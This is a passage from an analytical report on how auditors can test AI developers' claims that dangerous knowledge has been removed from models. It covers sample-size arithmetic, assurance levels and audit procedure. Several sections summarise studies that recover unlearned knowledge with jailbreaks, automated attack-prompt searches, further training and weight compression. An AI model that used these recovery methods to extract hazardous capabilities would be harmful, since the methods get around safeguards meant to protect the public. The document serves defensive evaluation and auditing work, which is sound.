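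Other results are less alarming. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 percent of words and word pieces, yet filtering with it greatly reduced medical ability. Shilov and colleagues used two filters to remove biology from a model's Wikipedia training data. One removed only the biology articles, and the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology. To restore performance on biology text, attackers needed 85 million tokens of further training after the first filter and 92 million after the stricter one. The biology in the related articles therefore made little difference to how much training attackers needed.

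These results come from small models and harmless subjects, so nobody can yet give an auditor a safe number of leftover documents. A weapon may depend on one unusual step, unlike knowledge of a language, which is spread over millions of sentences. The auditor should therefore set a tolerable miss rate much lower than 5 percent and check whether the missed documents have something in common. If all 5,000 are scanned papers that the filter couldn't read, they may contain a whole technique.

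Measuring the miss rate takes some care. Suppose 500 million documents pass the filter and 5,000 of them are dangerous. The auditor would have to draw about 300,000 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of reading. It is more efficient to mix known dangerous documents into a separate copy of the data, which nobody uses for training, and count how many the filter catches:

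| Known documents, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | Leftovers from 100,000 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 |

The result applies only to documents like the ones she used. If they all came from journals, she would learn little about how well the filter catches forum posts or laboratory notes. To look for other kinds of documents that the filter misses, she can run a different filter over the documents that passed and read a sample of those that scored just below the threshold.

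A developer can also limit what a model learns from dangerous documents that the labelling misses. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and let documents labelled as dangerous change only that part. After training, they set it to zero. In one experiment, Spanish was the unwanted subject, and a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. The final model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. They measured this effect only in models with up to 64 million weights. The method also adds a control that runs once per release, because someone has to set the reserved part to zero. If they forget, the public gets a model with the dangerous knowledge intact.

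### Access, and who might do the auditing

For these tests, an auditor needs the topic list, the filter's program and settings, samples of the training data, complete training and test logs, and the released weights. She also needs to interview the people who made the decisions and, if the claim covers attacks that train the model further, to run such training herself. Some of this material is dangerous, because a good forget set for weapons is a collection of the best texts on making them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

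Several of those researchers work at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, and their paper defines four levels of assurance for AI developers:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, plus company statements | $300,000–600,000 | Differences between written policy and practice |
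| AAL-2 | Months or more | Internal documents, interviews, samples of logs and training data | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Adds hardware checks and logs that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of |

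An AAL-1 audit could include good outcome tests, but it would justify almost no reliance on controls, because the auditor largely takes the company's word for them. At AAL-2 she repeats some of the company's own evaluations, reads release checklists and records of decisions, and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, which would help with an obvious weakness of letting developers choose and pay their own auditors.

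Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit departments that report to the board. Internal auditors can see more than outsiders and audit more often. At the pace of one major release every 110 days, an outsider who examined one release a year would see fewer than a third of them. The paper distinguishes audits of models, audits of the systems around them, such as access controls and logs, and audits of governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. An external auditor should treat the internal department as one of the developer's controls and test its work before relying on it.

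In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a reason to consider such a department. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues note that the commitment lets signatories decide who does the work and how. A developer could meet it even if nobody repeated any tests of its unlearning.

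Existing standards leave similar gaps. Bodkin and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates, covers whether a company has management processes for AI. That is useful background, but it doesn't show whether a particular filter caught the dangerous documents. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for their independence and their access to systems, data and documents. It does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the model, so an evaluator could meet the standard and still be unable to test most of the six controls.

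Bodkin and colleagues' own proposal, the comprehension audit, addresses a newer risk that staff will approve work they don't understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. An independent examiner picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work and any release that depends on it must wait until they can. For unlearning, the examiner might ask why the filter has its current threshold and what kinds of document it misses. If nobody can answer, the approval of the filter gives the auditor little assurance. But people can understand a filter and be wrong about how well it works, so the auditor would still have to test it.

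### From the evidence to a rating

For the developer's checks to stop a bad model, the tests must catch the excess knowledge, the tested weights must be the released ones, and the bad result must prevent the release. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then:

CR = 1 − (catch × match × stop)

Suppose the testers caught all 20 of the auditor's bad models, so she cautiously puts their chance of catching another at 86 percent. She has compared the released files with the tested ones herself, so she puts the chance that they match at 100 percent. From past delays and interviews, she judges that a failed test would stop the release 85 percent of the time. Control risk is then 1 − (0.86 × 1 × 0.85), or about 27 percent. If she thought a failed test had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the release, control risk would be 57 percent, even with the same test results.

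This table gives a rougher scale, in which each level also needs the evidence for the levels above it:

| Control risk | Evidence the auditor needs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None, or only the developer's description of its checks | Interviews and policies |
| 70% | A written release limit that matches the claim; records showing that a separate team ran unseen tests on this model; matching weights; no unexplained failures | Test logs, release decisions and file hashes |
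| 50% | She repeats the tests on the released weights and gets the same results; her specialists find no important gap in the questions or methods of attack | The secret questions, and the ability to run and further train the model |
| 30% | The testers catch at least 20 out of 20 bad models; past failures led to delays or repairs | Earlier versions, computing power and records of past releases |
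| 20% | The testers catch at least 30 out of 30 bad models, including kinds they have not seen before; she can follow training and release decisions as they happen | Roughly AAL-3 |

The percentages are judgements, apart from the limits on the testers' miss rate. If an auditor has evidence for the 50 percent level but doubts that managers would delay a launch, she should choose a higher figure. The scale goes no lower than 20 percent because even testers who succeed 30 times out of 30 could have a miss rate of almost 10 percent, and the auditor must also allow for an unfamiliar kind of failure or a manager who overrides the result.

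The auditor should not give any credit for an exception that allows a model to be released above the limit. Even if the developer followed its procedure exactly, with the right signatures and a written reason, its own test has shown that the claim is false.

A rating also doesn't stay valid for long. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the developer trains the model further, even for a harmless purpose, the tested weights are no longer the ones in use, and control risk returns to 100 percent until someone repeats the checks.

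## Setting the size of outcome tests on a released model

Once an auditor has rated inherent risk and control risk, she can work out how many questions to put to the released model. Suppose a developer has filtered dangerous material out of its training data and keeps the model's weights secret. It claims that nobody can prompt the model into answering more than 5 percent of a defined set of dangerous questions. The calculation is part of the same proposal as the ratings, and every input is an assumption:

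- Audit risk (AR) is 5 percent.
- Inherent risk (IR) is 80 percent, the top of the illustrative range for filtering when attackers can only write prompts.
- AP is 100 percent, so the auditor takes no credit for direct tests other than her sample of questions.
- The tolerable rate (p) is 5 percent.
- She expects no failures. A failure is a correct written answer that luck can't explain.

### From two ratings to a number of questions

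She starts with the plain audit risk equation and gives the developer's checks no credit, so control risk (CR) is 100 percent. The allowable risk that her sample misses the excess knowledge is:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP) = 0.05 / (0.8 × 1 × 1) = 0.0625

With a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the sample-size formula for invoices then gives the number of questions:

n = ln(0.0625) / ln(0.95) = 54.1

She rounds up to 55 questions. With control risk at 50 percent, TD doubles to 0.125, n falls to 40.5, and she needs 41.

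These samples are too small when inherent risk is this high. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 exceed the limit. If the developer's checks catch none of them, about 6 percent, or 48 models, will still pass a 55-question test. The 200 models within the limit also pass, so 48 of the 248 models that pass, or 19 percent, exceed the limit.

The posterior formula, which limits that share directly, gives a stricter TD:

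TD = 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) / (0.8 × CR × 1 × 0.95) = 0.0132 / CR

| Control risk | TD, plain equation | Questions | TD, posterior formula | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | 55 | 1.3% | 85 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 41 | 2.6% | 71 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 10 | 13.2% | 40 |

With 85 questions, about 10 of the 800 bad models pass alongside the 200 good ones, so just under 5 percent of the models that pass are bad. The bottom row is a limiting case, because the rating scale for developers' controls stops at 20 percent. At that level the posterior formula requires 54 questions.

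The formula assumes the auditor would know if the developer's tests had caught a problem, so she has to read the test log. If an earlier version failed and staff repaired it, she should rate inherent risk again for the repaired version.

Her estimate of inherent risk affects the sample size more than her rating of the controls does. With control risk at 100 percent, she needs 58 questions if inherent risk is 50 percent, 101 if it is 90 percent and 115 if it is 95 percent. No sample is large enough for an inherent risk of 100 percent. The tolerable rate matters even more, since a limit of 1 percent would require 431 questions in the original example.

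The assumption of no failures is also hard to meet. A model that can answer 1 percent of the questions is within the limit, yet it has only a 43 percent chance of completing 85 questions without a failure. After one failure in 85, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 7 percent at the same risk. Leslie thought it foolish to use a sample that allows no errors when an error is likely. If the auditor plans to allow one failure, she needs 124 questions, and the model with the 1 percent rate then passes 65 percent of the time.

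Multiple-choice questions need far larger samples. A model that knows 5 percent of the answers and guesses the rest scores 28.75 percent on four-option questions, compared with 25 percent for one that knows nothing. The auditor would need about 1,700 questions to have the same 1.3 percent risk of passing the model with some knowledge while failing the one with none only a tenth of the time. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), the WMDP benchmark has 3,668 questions, but only 1,273 on biology.

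### What reliance on controls saves

Each halving of control risk saves the auditor about 14 questions, or $28 if a question costs $2 to ask and grade. To justify lowering control risk from 100 to 20 percent, she would have to run 30 deliberately bad models past the developer's testers and have access that may cost several million dollars a year. She could then ask 31 fewer questions, which is not enough by itself to make testing an AI developer's controls worthwhile.

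The saving is larger when each test is expensive. Suppose a specialist spends half a day on each attempt to get one step of a weapon design out of the model, and each attempt costs $2,000. Fourteen fewer attempts would save $28,000.

But the auditor is unlikely to run 85 such exercises, or to choose them at random. She might run ten, on the routes the specialist thinks most likely to work. Ten random attempts would have a 60 percent chance of missing a model at the 5 percent limit. If the specialist chose so well that 30 percent of attempts on a bad model would succeed, that chance would be only 3 percent. She has no reliable way to know which figure is closer.

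A further-training run is not a random draw either, because it changes the whole model and the auditor can ask every question again afterwards. Ten runs on similar texts are closer to one test repeated ten times than to ten separate tests. The method that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use needs even more computing because it repeats both training and unlearning, and few auditors could pay for that on a large model.

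AP is the term in the equation that covers such work. If the auditor has reason to think her specialists would expose half of the bad models her questions would miss, she can set AP at 50 percent. She then needs 14 fewer questions, the same reduction she would get from halving control risk.

### When no number of questions is enough

The calculation so far assumes that if the model knows an answer, the auditor's question will bring it out. The PCAOB makes a similar assumption for financial audits when it treats nonsampling risk as negligible. For an AI model, the auditor also needs to include the chance, s, that her testing method can bring out residual knowledge at all.

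There are now two ways to miss the knowledge. With probability 1 − s, the method doesn't work on this model and every question comes back clean. With probability s, it does work, and she misses the knowledge only if her sample happens to contain no question that the model can answer:

TD = (1 − s) + s(1 − p)^n

If s is 80 percent, 85 questions give a TD of 21 percent, and a thousand give 20 percent, which is the lowest TD can go. In the example with control risk at 100 percent, at least 44 percent of the models that pass would be bad, however many questions she asked.

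Asking more questions can make up for a method that misses individual answers at random, but not for one that fails on the whole model. If the method worked on every model but brought out only 80 percent of the known answers, at random, a model able to answer 5 percent of the questions would appear able to answer only 4 percent. She could make up for that by asking 107 questions instead of 85.

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) show in *REBEL* how large the second problem can be. They tested models on 400 questions about fictitious authors whose details the models had supposedly unlearned. One model, trained to say that it didn't know, revealed nothing when they asked each question plainly. If s were 100 percent, a model at the 5 percent limit would have about a one in a billion chance of giving 400 clean results. The researchers then used an attack prompt and sampled 1,000 responses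 to each question, which recovered 4.75 percent of the correct answers. They recovered 22 percent by having a second language model write attack prompts, keep the ones that worked best and rewrite them, for up to 4,220 prompts.

An auditor with a 5 percent limit would have passed this model after either of the first two tests and failed it after the third. But some of the 22 percent may be false alarms, because the model that wrote the prompts had access to the correct answers and may have revealed them in the prompts. The auditor could check this by trying the same prompts on a model that never learned the facts.

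Good controls help more here than in the earlier calculation. With s at 80 percent and unlimited questions, lowering control risk from 100 to 20 percent reduces the share of bad models among those that pass from 44 to 14 percent. That is still well above 5 percent, so she also needs other methods.

If three methods each have an s of 80 percent and fail independently, all three fail with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. This table shows how many questions she needs if she tries every question with every method:

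| Control risk | One method | Two independent methods | Three independent methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No number is enough | No number is enough | 103 |
| 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough | 78 |
| 30% | No number is enough | 108 | 65 |
| 20% | No number is enough | 71 | 56 |

The results in this table depend mostly on the assumption that the methods fail independently. Suppose each method still fails 20 percent of the time overall, but there is a 10 percent chance that the knowledge is somewhere none of them can reach. The chance that all three fail is then 10.1 percent instead of 0.8 percent, and adding more methods with the same blind spot would not bring it below 10 percent.

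### How far recovery methods agree

Real methods of recovering removed knowledge overlap a good deal. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports results for four methods, used on models produced by four unlearning techniques. The methods were rephrasing the questions, holding longer conversations, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and making the model's answers more random. All four ranked the models in the same order, but jailbreaks recovered 11 to 14 percentage points more than rephrasing did on every model. An auditor who used all four would have something closer to one strong test and three weaker versions of it than to four independent tests. But the paper gives only one worst-case recovery score for each model and method, so readers can't tell whether the methods recovered the same facts.

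Different recovery methods can also give very different results. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning techniques on a small Llama model, using 40 questions about two fictitious authors. Several of the resulting models did very well on a standard measure of forgetting. Yet under eight kinds of attack prompt, 73 to 84 percent of responses leaked some of the information, compared with 87.5 percent for the original model. Asking the questions plainly in seven other languages produced measured leakage of only 2.95 percent. An auditor who used only translation could have passed these models at a 5 percent limit.

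*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well twelve unlearning techniques resisted jailbreaks, retraining on the forbidden subject, and training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Resistance to jailbreaks was more closely related to resistance to retraining on the subject than to resistance to unrelated training. An auditor who already uses jailbreaks may therefore get more new information from unrelated training, although retraining on the subject usually recovers more knowledge.

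In Rybak and colleagues' tests, how quickly a model relearned the facts only weakly predicted how well attack prompts worked. This may be compatible with Che and colleagues' finding that further training nearly always recovers at least as much knowledge as prompting. If training brings back most of the knowledge in almost every model, it is a good cautious test but can't distinguish models that are vulnerable to prompts from those that aren't.

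Some direct evidence supports mixing methods. Che and colleagues tried to predict each model's worst result under prompting from its results on four other tests. The correlation rose from 0.77 when all four tests used prompting to 0.83 when the four tests could include tampering, and the best combinations usually included several families of methods. The gain is modest, but tampering also took less compute than the best prompt searches.

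Developers and users often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which sometimes brings removed knowledge back. When Fan and colleagues compressed a model that had unlearned material from books, its score on that material rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Compressing a model produced by a different technique lowered its score from 24.4 to 8.2, but also removed much of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. On the WMDP questions, compression hardly changed either technique's score. An auditor can't predict the effect of compression from the full model, so they should test compressed versions if people will use them.

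The length of a test can also affect its result. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, one model regained 90 percent of the original performance after 290 steps of further training, while another took 820. An auditor who stopped at 300 steps would see nearly full recovery in the first model and might conclude that the removal had worked much better in the second.

### How reliable the tests are

The auditor also needs to know whether a test can distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that doesn't. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on a set of facts about fictitious authors and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then scored 12 measures on how well each separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The measures scored between 0.71 and 0.95.

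That was easier than an audit, because the 30 models with the facts had not gone through unlearning. The measure that scored 0.95 compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. When the researchers retrained unlearned models that had passed on this measure, the measure's robustness score was only 0.43. This means, roughly, that models that had never seen the facts improved less than half as much as the unlearned models did, so many of the unlearned models probably still held some of the knowledge.

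Tests can also appear to find knowledge that a model never had. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used a model that predates the fictitious authors. They trained it on some of the questions about these authors, and its accuracy on the remaining questions rose considerably. The model can't have recovered those answers from its original training, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions.

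Prompts can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues calculated that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than is needed to supply the correct answers for a 55 percent score on WMDP-Bio. This shows only that a prompt has room for the answers. They also optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, then used it on the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. But the original model already knew some biology, so part of the gain may have come from real knowledge that the prompt drew out.

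The answer format also makes a large difference. With one attack prompt, Feng and colleagues found that an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when it chose a letter but 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge that shows up in written answers. Fan and colleagues found that two techniques left models with almost the same multiple-choice scores, 27 and 28 percent. When the models wrote their own answers, the first gave the correct content 16 percent of the time and the second 2 percent. The second model's low score is hard to interpret because some of its answers were gibberish, and a damaged model may still hold knowledge that someone could recover by repairing it.

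Graders make mistakes too. Gupta and colleagues used an automated judge to decide whether each response leaked information. They checked ten of its decisions by hand and agreed with seven. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

An auditor can estimate s by trying her methods on models whose contents she knows. She would teach some models a set of harmless facts, hide the facts with several unlearning techniques, and test whether her methods find them. If they succeed on all of 30 models, she can be 95 percent confident that s is at least 90 percent for models like those. To rely on one method alone with control risk at 100 percent, she would need an s of 98.7 percent, which would take 227 successes without a miss to show, so combining methods is more practical.

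She also needs negative controls, which are models that never learned the facts. If a method "recovers" the facts from them, the method itself is supplying the answers. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends such controls for tests of whether models have memorised texts. It also notes that researchers in that field tolerate missed cases more often than false alarms. For an auditor looking for weapons knowledge, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, so she should adjust any test she borrows from that field.

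### When developer and auditor use the same questions

An outcome test can lose most of its value if the developer and the auditor use the same benchmark. Suppose 800 of 1,000 models exceed the limit. The developers' tests, all based on a public benchmark, catch 640 of them. The other 160 retain dangerous knowledge only on topics that the benchmark leaves out. Control risk is therefore 20 percent (160 of 800).

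An auditor who uses the same benchmark will pass all 160 bad models, along with the 200 good ones. Her detection risk is 100 percent, and 44 percent of the models she passes are bad. She would calculate that share as 14 percent if she assumed that her test would miss 20 percent of the bad models that reached it, independently of the developers' tests. A financial auditor makes the same mistake when he checks sales against the forged shipping records that fooled the clerk.

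Developers can make this worse by using a benchmark to guide the removal. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the WMDP-Bio questions as its forget set for biology and measures success by the fall in accuracy on WMDP-Bio. This is a reasonable way to compare research methods under the same conditions. But if a developer did this, an auditor who asked those questions would learn mainly that the developer had trained the model to get them wrong.

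Training on the benchmark's accompanying texts does not fully solve the problem. *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46.1 percent of the correct answers to WMDP's cybersecurity questions contained a keyword that appeared anywhere in the texts the benchmark provides for removal. The figure for biology was 92.9 percent, but many of those matches were coincidences. A developer could thus remove what the texts teach and still leave the model able to answer many of the questions, or suppress the questions' topics and leave other dangerous knowledge in place. Neither the removal nor the test would cover knowledge that is missing from both the texts and the questions.

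Shared tools can also create blind spots. Rybak and colleagues used one language model both to write attack prompts and to judge the answers, and Gupta and colleagues based their tests on REBEL. If a developer and an auditor use the same attack program, they will miss the same kinds of leak even if their questions differ. Methods that don't depend on the model's answers can help. Goel and colleagues propose checking a model's internal activity for traces of the forget set, though this can't reveal topics missing from that set.

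### A procedure for the auditor

The following steps apply these results to the example. The numbers would change with the inputs.

1. Set a minimum that doesn't depend on control risk, as US accounting rules do for every relevant assertion. The auditor asks 103 sampled questions, each with at least three methods from different families, plus every question that specialists have marked as critical. One method should search for prompts and adapt them to the model's answers, and one should train the model further. At up to 4,220 prompts per question, the search could take about 435,000 prompts for the sampled questions, but a computer can send them unattended. She can use a low control risk to reduce the number of expert exercises and long training runs beyond this minimum.

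2. Write down the rules before testing. They should state what counts as a correct answer, how many failures she allows, how long each training run lasts and how often she repeats each question. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 tries, she has to ask about 300 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

3. Use unseen questions that need written answers, drawn from her own specialists' list of topics. She should replace them after each audit, because a developer who has seen the failed questions can train the next model to avoid them.

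4. Check the methods on models with known contents. She tries each method on models with hidden facts to see what it misses, and on models that never learned them to see what it invents. If several methods miss the same hidden facts, she should count them as one method.

5. Keep part of the test unpredictable. The developer needs to know the claim and the general kinds of attack it covers, but not the exact prompts, languages or training texts. She might also add a new method in each audit, or test a compressed version of the model without notice.

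6. Treat an unexpected failure as evidence about the developer's controls. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who finds more errors than her risk assessments would lead her to expect has to revise those assessments. The AI auditor should first repeat the failed question on a model that never learned the subject, to rule out a false alarm. If the failure is real, the developer's checks have missed something, and she returns control risk to 100 percent until she knows why. She then compares the question with the developer's own tests. If they covered the topic, the fault may lie in their methods or grading. If they did not, she needs more questions on that topic and on others the developer may have left out. She also has to carry out the expert exercises and training runs that she had skipped because she trusted the controls.
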